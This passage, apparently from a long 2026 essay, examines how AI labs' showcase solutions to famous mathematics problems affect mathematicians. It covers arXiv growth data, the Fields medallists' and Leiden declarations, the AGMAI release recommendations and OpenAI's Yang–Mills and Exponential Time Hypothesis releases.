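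A more serious problem with the comparison is that Myers measured the cost of drawing researchers away from topics that were still worth pursuing. A showcase can make the old topic less valuable. Suppose a mathematician values her present topic at 10 and a new one at 8, and that learning the new one would cost her 5. A funder would have to add more than 7 to make her move. If an AI solves her main problem and the value of her topic falls to 2, moving leaves her with 3, so she changes topic without any grant. Her high switching cost then adds to her loss but no longer protects the field from being redirected.

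Newcomers have less to lose because they have not yet invested years in a topic. This may be why so many entrants to prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time. If showcases redirect mathematics, the change will probably appear first in the topics new doctoral students choose.

### Breadth: what AI users study

Wider use of AI could also change which topics a field studies, because people choose problems that suit their tools. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified about 311,000.

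Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. To measure this range, Hao and colleagues used a model to place each paper at a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, which clustered in areas with plentiful data.

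The 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper and doesn't show that any science became narrower over time. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so other researchers could have continued to cover the same ground. The career advantages are also hard to interpret, because Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had ever published an AI paper as an AI user, and prolific authors have more chances to publish one. If every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, someone with 50 papers would have a 39% chance of being counted, compared with 5% for someone with five. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

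In mathematics, precisely stated problems could have the same effect that plentiful data had in the natural sciences. Individual mathematicians would then benefit from using AI, while the field as a whole concentrated on questions that suit the models. This may not hold, because Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics, and most of the AI in their data was older pattern-finding software. A model that can write proofs might instead help mathematicians enter unfamiliar subfields, which would broaden the range of topics.

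### Mathematics papers since late 2025

Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, used the timing of AI releases to study submissions to arXiv. Earlier researchers had dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looked machine-written, but critics replied that this method tends to pick out an author's busiest months. Contaldi avoided this problem by not trying to detect AI text. He fitted a steady growth trend with a seasonal pattern, searched for the months in which a change in growth rate would most improve the fit, and only then compared those months with release dates. Claude Opus 5.5 did the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours.

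Growth in papers outside computer science accelerated in February 2026, a few months after companies had released models that could work for long periods without supervision. In mathematics, growth accelerated in March or April. From December 2025 to September 2026, mathematics submissions averaged 27% above their earlier trend, the largest excess of any field. The archive received 8,203 mathematics papers in September, compared with 3,945 a year earlier. About two-thirds of that growth came from an increase in the number of authors, so a few people submitting many papers cannot explain most of it.

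The timing favours access to AI tools over publicity as the explanation for the growth in submissions. Contaldi's search found no change in growth after the Olympiad results of July 2025, and mathematics submissions were already accelerating before OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May 2026. Growth then became much steeper. Compared with the same month a year earlier, submissions were up 46% in July 2026, 79% in August and 108% in September, the months of OpenAI's ten results and its Navier–Stokes proof. These showcases may have persuaded more people to try AI, but authors were also getting stronger public models, and monthly counts can't separate the two effects.

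Theorists and experimenters in particle physics make a useful comparison because they share conferences and publishing habits. Yearly growth in submissions rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026 among theorists, but fell from 14% to 11% among experimenters. Contaldi's explanation is that AI helps most where a researcher can finish a paper at a desk.

Single-author papers also increased, by 70% in mathematics and 71% in condensed matter physics, between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. In condensed matter physics, no lab had staged anything like the Navier–Stokes announcement. Contaldi asks whether established researchers are now using AI for work that would once have involved students, but submission records don't include career stage. Hao and colleagues found that natural science teams using AI had an average of two junior members instead of three.

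In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) examined how far the number of mathematics papers had diverged from the trend in other fields. They compared the archive's mathematics section with a "synthetic" version, a weighted mixture of 18 other sections, which had closely tracked the real one from 2018 to 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, the real section listed 47,127 papers, 11.9% more than the synthetic version's 42,113. This gap is smaller than Contaldi's 27% mainly because the other fields were also growing faster than usual. If AI contributed to their growth, the 11.9% figure understates its effect on mathematics.

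Nee and colleagues then repeated the exercise for other fields. Mathematics had the largest break among the 15 fields that could be matched well, which would happen one time in 15 if the ranking were random. When they tested the method on early 2025, before the surge, its prediction was off by 6.6%. The 2026 gap is suggestive, but it is less than twice as large as that error. Nee and colleagues say their comparison does not identify how much of the gap AI caused.

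Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, provide a more direct link to AI. They had a language model read 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 and look for statements about AI use. The share of papers disclosing a substantive contribution, such as help with a proof, rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% in August. Some of that rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose, and there is no comparison group. The figures are still useful beside Contaldi's growth rates for individual subfields:

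| Subfield | September 2026 papers as a multiple of September 2025 (Contaldi) | Papers disclosing substantive AI use, March–August 2026 (Jin, Ke and Sui) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential geometry | 2.9 | 3.9% |
| Number theory | 2.4–2.5 | 8.0% |
| Functional analysis | 2.4–2.5 | 5.3% |
| Combinatorics | 2.3 | 11.7% |
| Algebraic geometry | 2.0 | 6.5% |
| Optimisation and control | 1.6 | 2.9% |
| Numerical analysis | 1.6 | 1.9% |

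The two most computational subfields grew least and disclosed the least AI use. In the other subfields, growth and disclosed use are poorly matched, since differential geometry grew fastest with fairly little disclosed use. Combinatorics and number theory, which contain many of the Erdős problems that labs have featured, both grew faster than mathematics as a whole. The counts therefore show no sign that people are abandoning the subfields most exposed to lab demonstrations.

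Paper counts could still hide an exodus of specialists, because they measure output and not people's choices. Suppose a subfield has 100 specialists who each write one paper a year. If half of them leave and 75 newcomers using AI write two papers each, output doubles to 200 despite the departures. Nee and colleagues found some evidence of such newcomers. The number of authors who had at least five mathematics papers in eight months, but none in the same months of the previous two years, rose from 90 to 267.

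Jin, Ke and Sui also counted 510 named open problems that authors described as fully resolved in papers with substantive AI use. OpenAI's October release, the largest showcase, contained about 234 full solutions. If mathematicians move to other topics because fewer open problems remain, ordinary users may have done more than OpenAI's release to reduce the number. However, the count of 510 is certainly too high, because it includes the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. Nobody has systematically checked the other claims.

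None of these three studies follows the same mathematicians from one topic to another. Researchers could adapt Borjas and Doran's method to do so by scoring each mathematician's earlier papers for overlap with the subfields that labs have featured and, separately, with the subfields that models handle well. If overlap with the featured subfields predicted who changed topic, even among mathematicians with the same score for subfields that models handle well, publicity would be a likely cause. The study would need several years of data because most mathematicians publish few papers.

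## Is the effect harmful? The mathematicians' case and the replies

Paper counts show that mathematicians are producing more, but not whether mathematics is better or worse off, which depends partly on what mathematics is for. The best-known argument that the effect is harmful is the declaration that 25 Fields medallists published on 11 September 2026. They are right that AI companies pursue solutions to problems, though universities and prize committees rewarded solutions first. Their view that understanding matters more than solutions is a value judgement, and some of their colleagues reject it. Some early evidence supports their forecast of damage, but most of it concerns capable AI in general rather than the labs' choice of demonstration tasks.

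### The medallists' argument

The declaration appeared three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that it grew out of a week of discussions and regretted that there had been no time to consult more widely. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc at LMU, reports in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

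The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields, and that AI could speed up genuine mathematical study. What they object to is "the push by AI companies to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark". They propose no specific rules. They call on mathematicians, companies and society to address the matter urgently, without saying which problems a lab should leave alone or what it should disclose. Their argument has four steps, each of which has drawn a serious reply:

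| Step in the argument | Main reply | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solving problems is a tool and proxy for understanding | Many good mathematicians want solutions for their own sake | Value, with a factual part: how well the proxy works |
| 2. AI companies pursue the proxy | Universities, journals and prize committees reward it too | Empirical |
| 3. Rushed mass solution removes the problems, credit and time through which ideas and students develop | Solved problems lead to new ones, and anyone with a good model can now attack them | Empirical, and largely a forecast |
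| 4. The practice therefore harms mathematics | The public gains from the answers, whoever finds them | Value, resting on steps 1 and 3 |

### Solving and understanding

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, refused to sign the letter mainly because of step 1. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he places mathematicians on a spectrum from those who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who want to understand and value problems as a means. He thinks the field has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to models but has never paid him. He is also on the Advisory Group that OpenAI consults.

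Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, goes further and says that mathematicians have no consensus about their goals. But one of his arguments helps the medallists. A computer could prove theorems for ever by applying the rules of deduction to the standard axioms. It could also list every possible statement in alphabetical order and call each one a conjecture. Nobody would admire the result, so the number of theorems proved or conjectures settled can't be the goal in itself. Gowers could agree, because people who love solving problems still care a great deal about which ones they solve.

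Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change. In his reply, one of the two that Proofs and Prompts published, he cites computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that nobody can fully absorb. He expects formally verified machine proofs to continue this history. These precedents fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis less well. Different people understood different parts of the classification, and mathematicians who used computers in earlier proofs generally knew the strategy their programs were carrying out. When Lean certified the Riemann proof, nobody had yet written out the argument for human readers.

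Step 1 also depends on the factual question of whether solved problems used to be a good sign of understanding and no longer are. In his August 2026 essay, Tao describes how solving problems used to serve the field's other goals. A hard problem would produce a new technique, a community would form around it, and students would learn it from textbooks. He fears that AI will trigger Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. One of his reasons is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding gaps between a measure and the thing measured. Lean closes that gap for correctness, but no program yet closes it for insight.

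However, a proxy can become less reliable without any loss of understanding. Suppose people solve ten famous problems in a decade, and eight of the solutions contain a method that others later use. AI then solves 300 more, and 30 of those solutions contain such a method. The share of solutions with a useful method falls from 80% to 12%, but the number of useful methods rises from eight to 38. Understanding would suffer only if people stopped producing the original eight and also failed to extract the methods from the AI proofs. The case for harm therefore depends mostly on step 3.

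Some writers find step 1 reassuring. Klainerman argues that people who expect machines to replace mathematicians misunderstand the purpose of mathematics. In his view, mathematicians aim to make discoveries and use proofs to validate them. If he is right, a machine that proves theorems takes over only part of their work, although it is the part the profession credits most.

### Who made solutions the measure

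The replies to step 2 mostly concede it. Doğan answers "Well, of course" to the charge that companies have different goals from mathematicians. He complains that mathematicians themselves built the reward system, in which departments count papers and citations and committees judge postdocs by their publication lists. He writes that it would be strange to spend decades rewarding output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He thinks the medallists wasted a good opportunity to call for reform of their own institutions.

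The economist Gans (2026) similarly observes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians decided the Millennium Prize Problems deserved more attention and put $1 million on each. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the Clay Mathematics Institute also wanted the prizes to emphasise the value of working on the deepest problems. OpenAI chose a target that mathematicians had already marked as important.

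The mathematician András Juhász suspects some of his colleagues of changing their minds when it suited them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he recalls that solving a famous hundred-year-old problem used to be the pinnacle of a career. He writes that the view that problems are just proxies started to circulate only after AI overtook people at solving problems in some areas. This is unfair to earlier critics, since Thurston complained about theorem-credits in 1994, and Bessis did so in *The fall of the theorem economy* in April 2026, before the unit distance result.

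Bessis describes how the old system failed him, with no AI involved. He found his best theorem just before his last invited conference talk, after he had left academia to found a company. He added it as a remark at the bottom of his final slide, hoping that a young mathematician would work it out properly. He now thinks this was stupid, because his announcement had "killed the incentive" for others to work out the details. A lab that announces a proof without explaining it creates the same problem on a larger scale, because it takes the credit for being first and the profession offers little reward for the remaining work.

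Whatever the labs do, mathematicians could therefore reduce the damage by changing what they reward, as Tao recommends. But a flaw in the reward system matters more when a much larger producer exploits it. In *Math 2.0* (2026), a post about his public lecture at the California Institute of Technology, Tao attributes the present state of mathematics to an "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI". In his slides for the lecture, he explains that the labs put mathematics ahead of other applications because proofs are checkable and need no physical experiments, and because models can learn from an enormous digital literature.

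Doğan finds the medallists' surprise naive, since Tao spent years encouraging mathematicians to engage with AI. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier and now calls it "that infamous advertisement". A change of mind doesn't weaken the argument, and Tao had already warned about the industry's financial incentives in his August essay, before Navier–Stokes.

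### What mathematicians lose when AI solves a problem

The first of several possible losses in step 3 is the supply of problems. Willison quotes Tao as saying that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion". Yet Tao writes in his slides that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved, even after massive computation, and that the supply is infinite. The two statements are compatible because most of the infinite supply is useless to a doctoral student, who needs a problem hard enough to teach something but easy enough to finish.

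AI makes such problems harder to recognise. In posts on 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that no clear frontier separates the problems AI can solve from those it can't. He blamed rapid change and the companies' refusal to disclose their failures. The labs could remove the second cause by listing, as well as counting, the problems their models failed to solve.

Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to new lines of research, so mathematicians will have deeper questions to ask. The unit distance result supports his view, since Bloom and three colleagues soon applied related techniques to another Erdős conjecture. They could do this because they understood the new construction, and a proof that people can't yet read will lead to less new research.

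A solved problem can still be good training. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the statement that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. He looked at the gaps between the successive cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, which are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those numbers are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that the same process applied to nth powers always ends in the constant n!, and he understood the topic much better when he later met it in class. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that. Children can still learn this way if they resist looking up the answer. A doctoral thesis has to contain something new, so the loss of open problems mainly affects doctoral students.

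Early-career mathematicians can also lose credit. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, describes a case from early 2026. Sidharth Hariharan, by then a first-year doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, had spent almost two years with colleagues translating Maryna Viazovska's proof about sphere packing in eight dimensions into Lean. Most of the team were early in their careers. Math Inc., a start-up, contributed to the project in November 2025 and then stopped communicating. It finished the formal proof in secret to show off its new proving agent.

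Avigad considers the finished proof almost worthless by itself, because nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library for later projects. Its leaders feared that if the company declared the work done, nobody would have a reason to improve the code. Math Inc. then cooperated with them on giving credit and promised to help with the revisions. This is the clearest case for step 3, because a company's choice of showcase directly threatened young researchers' reward for two years of work. It also shows that a company can repair much of the damage if it wants to. Juhász points out that mathematicians have always scooped one another, and says he thinks twice before discussing his own ideas. But a human rival could rarely have finished such a project so quickly.

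The last loss is time. Tao divides problem-solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and putting it in textbooks in its most natural form. AI has sped up the first two stages much more than the last two, which depend on many people. He also worries that AI-written proofs can be so smooth that they lack the clues human authors give about where the difficulty lies, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. He proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

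A backlog of unchecked proofs already exists. By August, the Erdős problems website held dozens of AI-generated proofs, a substantial number of which no expert had volunteered to check. But hobbyists and students using public models had submitted many of the site's AI results, so the labs' announcements can't be the only cause of the backlog.

Sergey Gusev and David Bernal Neira of Purdue University make this argument in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a field or topic but no scientific ideas, and told them not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had produced so much work in optimisation and physical science that Gusev and Bernal Neira expected a full review to take months. They found no major error in the part they checked. Some of the results came from a model that had been on public sale for almost two months. They conclude that no company can control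 how fast this happens, but they share the medallists' concern about rushed announcements.

Evidence from mathematics supports them for ordinary research problems, but not for the most famous ones. In the second round of First Proof, which used models available to the public by 28 May 2026, at least one AI system gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten questions. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. By contrast, Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid several million to about ten million dollars for the Navier–Stokes run, which used a model no customer could buy. For a while, then, a lab can decide whether such a problem is solved this year or later. It loses some of that control when comparable models go on sale and prices fall.

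The effect on students is the hardest part of step 3 to test. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, reports that a student came to her office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement to discuss it and said, "I really need some therapy." In late October another student told her that they no longer felt like making any effort, because models could do everything with just a prompt. This second student was reacting to the tools rather than to a showcase like the Navier–Stokes announcement. Older mathematicians have choices that these students lack. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI and mathematical discovery, reports that a colleague of the author said over lunch soon after the October release, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire."

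Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, nevertheless finds the tone of mathematicians' published responses generally positive. Those responses come from people who write essays for well-known mathematics blogs, many of whom have secure jobs. The MIT survey, which reached people without secure jobs, found a much more negative mood.

### Whether the answers are worth the cost

Even if step 3 is correct, the gains might outweigh the losses. Juhász asks what the public would think of cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but preferred to spend years on experiments for the sake of their own understanding. He argues that either the problems mathematicians study matter to other people, or the profession faces an awkward question about why it studies them. Anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain problems should therefore explain how that would benefit the public.

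Juhász makes a strong case against a ban, but the medallists did not ask for one. His comparison with medicine is also loose, because a patient can take a drug that nobody fully understands, whereas a theorem in pure mathematics usually helps outsiders only after people have connected it to something else. Tao writes that many applications become feasible only once mathematicians have fully digested the theory behind them. Aaronson likewise expected any applications of the October results to depend on people understanding the ideas. If they are right, the public benefit that Juhász wants comes largely from the slow stages that the medallists want to protect.

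The medallists also claim that AI-conceived ideas would "never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them. This assumes a limit on what AI can do, and such assumptions have done badly in 2026. Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, reports that the systems he works with already produce beautiful new ideas, well beyond quick calculation. Litt advises mathematicians not to retreat to whatever models still do poorly, because universities adapt much more slowly than models improve. Both men still expect a growing need for mathematicians. Litt's reason would hold even if AI were perfect, because people would still have answers they didn't understand. But that only helps the profession if someone will pay for human understanding, which is again a question of values.

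### What the Leiden Declaration adds

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* began at a conference of about 60 people from ten countries at Leiden University in September 2025. Harris (2026) reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that 16 participants started drafting it at the end of that week and consulted colleagues for eight months. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed by 11 June 2026, nine days after its release, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. By the time Gowers wrote *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, it had more than 3,000 signatures. Gowers had attended the conference but did not sign, though he says disagreement with anything concrete was not the main reason.

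Unlike the medallists, the Leiden group made specific recommendations. Eleven are for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders, and four for policymakers. The group gave companies no numbered list, and noted that mathematicians do not have the standing in corporate decisions that they have in public policy. It asked that collaborations with industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of one another.

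Two of the group's warnings are separate from the medallists' argument. One is that research questions may gain priority because they suit automation rather than because experts think them significant. This would be bad for mathematics even if solving problems were its main purpose, so Gowers's objection to step 1 doesn't affect this warning. The warning can be checked against evidence, and the labs' choices already support it. Google DeepMind's team, for example, tried only the 353 Erdős problems that somebody had written in formal logic. It is still unknown whether mathematicians are following the labs towards such problems.

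*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) partly answers this warning. Braverman objects that asking "What will happen to mathematics?" makes mathematicians into spectators, and he wants them to decide for themselves what happens. Established professors can do this fairly easily, but a doctoral student has to care about what a hiring committee will find interesting in three years.

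The group also warns that AI use may become rewarded for its own sake, which would distort hiring, funding and recognition and disadvantage people who lack access to the tools or are unwilling to use them. There is some evidence for this. The new research posts in New York are for AI-enabled discovery, and OpenAI limited its free access to universities with high research activity. But both cases concern AI use in general, and neither shows that a demonstration on a famous problem changed anyone's chances of a job.

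### Three different complaints

Much of the dispute is confused because people combine three complaints. Some mathematicians object to AI solving mathematical problems at all. *News, rumors, gossip*, a newsletter post, describes a preprint in which Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics. The second complaint is about which problems the companies choose, and the third is about how they announce results. The Leiden group raised the third when it expressed worry about press releases with no research paper, and so did Steven Miller when he charged in August that OpenAI had presented his argument as its own.

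Imagining two changes in the labs' behaviour helps to tell the complaints apart:

| Complaint | If labs still solved famous problems but published carefully, with full credit | If labs tested models only on private questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves problems at all | Remains | Remains, because people with public models would continue |
| Companies choose the wrong problems | Remains | Mostly disappears |
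| Companies announce results badly | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |

The medallists' declaration raises all three issues. Their phrase about problem-solving "as a benchmark" concerns the choice of targets, and their criticism of rushed write-ups concerns announcements. Their fear that years of training will lose their purpose would apply to any sufficiently capable AI. Litt thinks this last issue is the basic one, and that mathematicians need a plan that works however the labs behave. Avigad gives an example unrelated to showcases. Mathematics departments earn much of their funding by teaching engineers, and engineering departments may stop needing those courses if AI can do the work the courses teach.

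Only the complaint about targets directly concerns the choice of demonstration tasks, and it has the least evidence of its own. The Math Inc. episode and the labs' preference for problems a computer can check both support it. Most of the other harms mathematicians describe would continue, though probably more slowly, if every lab switched to private test questions.

Some critics would still object if the labs addressed all three complaints. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, a letter to be published in the *Notices of the AMS*, welcomes AI as a remarkable new tool that could help mathematicians overcome excessive specialisation. But he objects to who owns it. He believes that the leading American labs want "the privatization of all scientific inquiry", with mathematical research sold by subscription. Careful citations and a better choice of problems would not change that business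 model.

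## Who sets the agenda: release rules, refusals and alternatives

AI companies choose which problems to demonstrate their models on, and mathematicians cannot overrule them. Mathematicians have had more influence over how the companies release results. Ten days after the Fields medallists' declaration, OpenAI announced that it was working with an outside advisory group, and its October release followed part of the group's advice. OpenAI did not accept the request to stop testing unreleased models on advanced problems, which would have changed its choice of tasks the most.

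### The Advisory Group

OpenAI asked several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to the home page of the Advisory Group, or AGMAI. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten, all Fields medallists. Another member, Melanie Matchett Wood, says in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the group will advise any AI company that wants its help.

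*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) says that only the nine members take part in their discussions and that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing limiting what they say in public. The group therefore seems free to reach its own opinions, but it had less control over its agenda. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of results that the company already had. The members could influence how OpenAI released those results, but not which problems the model had attempted.

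Hairer accepts that the labs can ignore the advice and will probably use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor scholarship if they refused to explain how to do better. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the labs could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had wanted to. He suggested that mathematicians organise themselves instead. OpenAI's next release was a first test of their disagreement.

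### Advice and practice in October

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on 29 September, eight days after the group's launch. More than 600 people had answered its request for feedback, and it reported that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported the recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were volunteers answering questions about one OpenAI announcement. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the advice had support, but not of what the whole profession thinks of each item.

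The members first asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. A lab could meet this request by testing only models it has already released. Mathematicians would then have the same tools as the lab, but this would not keep any problem unsolved for long, because anyone could try it. The request would therefore do more to equalize access than to protect a doctoral student's thesis problem.

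The remaining recommendations assume that labs will continue. The group wants a mathematician who fully understands a result to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual. If nobody understands the result, it wants the lab to meet a longer list of conditions. The table compares the main conditions with the release of 6 October, using OpenAI's announcement and outside assessments, including Gasarch's (2026) post on the Computational Complexity blog, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*.

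| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | OpenAI published results from an internal model and said it would keep testing such models | Rejected |
| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used GitHub under its own account, with rules for revisions and citations, and kept looking for a community-hosted site | Not met |
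| Search the literature and cite earlier ideas | Promised to improve citations in later releases | Incomplete |
| Write readable papers with clear introductions | Gasarch found most, and perhaps all, hard to read even for experts | Mostly not met |
| Publish the model's name, the prompts and a summary of its reasoning for each result | Gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and called the model "an internal frontier model" | Met for few results |
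| State the time taken and the estimated cost | Estimated computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Largely met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Gave complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems and promised more | Partly met |
| Explain how the lab chose the problems | Left outsiders unable to tell how it had assembled the full list | Mostly not met |
| State how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempts | Partly met |
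| Fund human understanding through existing non-profit institutions | Promised workshops and conferences, then joined the Simons Foundation's programme | Met in form |

OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, and its October release supports this because it included an attempt count, which the August release lacked. Buzzi's doubt that the advice would be of any use therefore looks too strong, although OpenAI followed the advice least where the group asked it to give up control.

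Lack of time doesn't fully explain the unreadable papers. Gasarch reports that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the longest-awaited proofs, and got a better-written version. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same. The Advisory Group had already pointed out that language models make such improvements easy, and had asked labs to make them before release so that mathematicians would not have to.

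The two items about selection matter most for the field's incentives. Suppose a lab tries 500 problems in graph theory and solves 90, then tries 500 in geometry and solves 10. If it announces only the 100 solutions, students in both subjects may conclude that their own problems will soon be solved. The breakdown by subject would show that the model solved 18% in graph theory and 2% in geometry. But the group asked only for the number of failures, not a list of them, so even if a lab complied fully, a student could not tell whether the model had tried her problem.

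### Three results and three kinds of release

On 26 October, OpenAI announced results in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said that the company had asked outside experts to act as shepherds. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (字母榜, 2026) says the shepherds' job was to understand and check the proofs, write clear explanations, make sure earlier work got credit, and decide how to make the material public. The shepherds advised a different release strategy for each result.

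OpenAI immediately published the proof of the local smoothing conjecture and its Lean version. The shepherds prepared a clearer version of the second result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, before it was published. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of them must be in its named position. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps, which is about 1,000 for ten switches. Faster methods were known, but the hypothesis was that the number of steps must still grow exponentially. Disproving it means that for any number c above 1, however close, some method needs at most about c^n steps.

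Ryan Williams of MIT led the work and recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that OpenAI neither paid them nor asked them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable. The team planned to write a fully human-readable proof, hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and meet in person in 2027.

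Working without pay helps protect the shepherds' independence, but it favours people with secure salaries. A postdoc whose contract ends next summer can't easily spend months explaining a company's proof. OpenAI also chose who got early access, which is an advantage because the first people to understand a new method are well placed to find its next use.

The third result, on Yang–Mills theory, caused the main dispute. This theory is the mathematical framework behind modern accounts of the forces between elementary particles. Physicists had used its quantum version successfully for decades without a proof that it exists as a consistent mathematical object. Solving the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium problem requires this proof and a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's result dealt with existence but not with the particle's mass.

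Five physicists took on the review. David Gross chairs the group, according to the KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, and the group decided to withhold the proof while checking it. The Advisory Group objected almost immediately. Its members wrote that everyone should have the same access, in a passage theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on 27 October. They argued that OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalization, which was now complete, so "there is no scientific reason for delaying the release any further".

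On 3 November, the physicists Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were still checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched those that physicists and mathematicians use. They hoped to publish the Lean proof the following week. The 1,147 pages of ordinary text would be published later, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. A Hindustan Times article, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), was still criticising the company's lack of transparency that same week.

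The check found problems. Douglas and colleagues reported on 25 November that OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. They think these problems justify a short, fixed delay before publication, much as arXiv's moderators hold new papers for a few days.

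They nevertheless released everything they still had that day, 30 days after the announcement, and marked it as unassessed. They had decided that a group applying a delay policy should not also set it, and that physicists should first debate the policy openly, preferably through a professional society. They also promised not to delay any release in the meantime.

Both sides had a good argument, because OpenAI had separated the announcement from the proof. The American Mathematical Society's warning about premature claims applies here. A young physicist working on the same question learned on 26 October that a solution existed, but could not study it for weeks. She had reason to stop her own work and nothing yet to build on. OpenAI could have avoided most of this harm by waiting until the check was finished and publishing the result, the proof and the physicists' assessment together. Some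 people would have spent another month on a solved problem, but they would then have had the proof.

### Whether other labs follow the same rules

The Advisory Group addressed its recommendations to every lab whose models could greatly affect mathematics. Anthropic's actions match some of them. It joined OpenAI in supporting the Simons Foundation's programme, and the Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November came with a complete formalization but no readable paper. Google DeepMind waited to announce its 2025 Olympiad score at the organisers' request, which shows that it will sometimes accept a rule about timing. None of these decisions commits either company to all the recommendations.

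Competition makes a voluntary rule hard to keep, as the September announcements about the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations showed. Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also produced a disproof of the hypothesis by 7 November. A lab that spends a month improving its citations may therefore lose priority to one that doesn't.

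A dated, sealed deposit with a neutral archive would reduce this risk. The lab could show later that it had the proof on a certain day without announcing it then. Such deposits would also help mathematicians who are afraid to mention unfinished work, if they trust the archive. They would not stop labs from racing to solve famous problems.

### Refusing to cooperate

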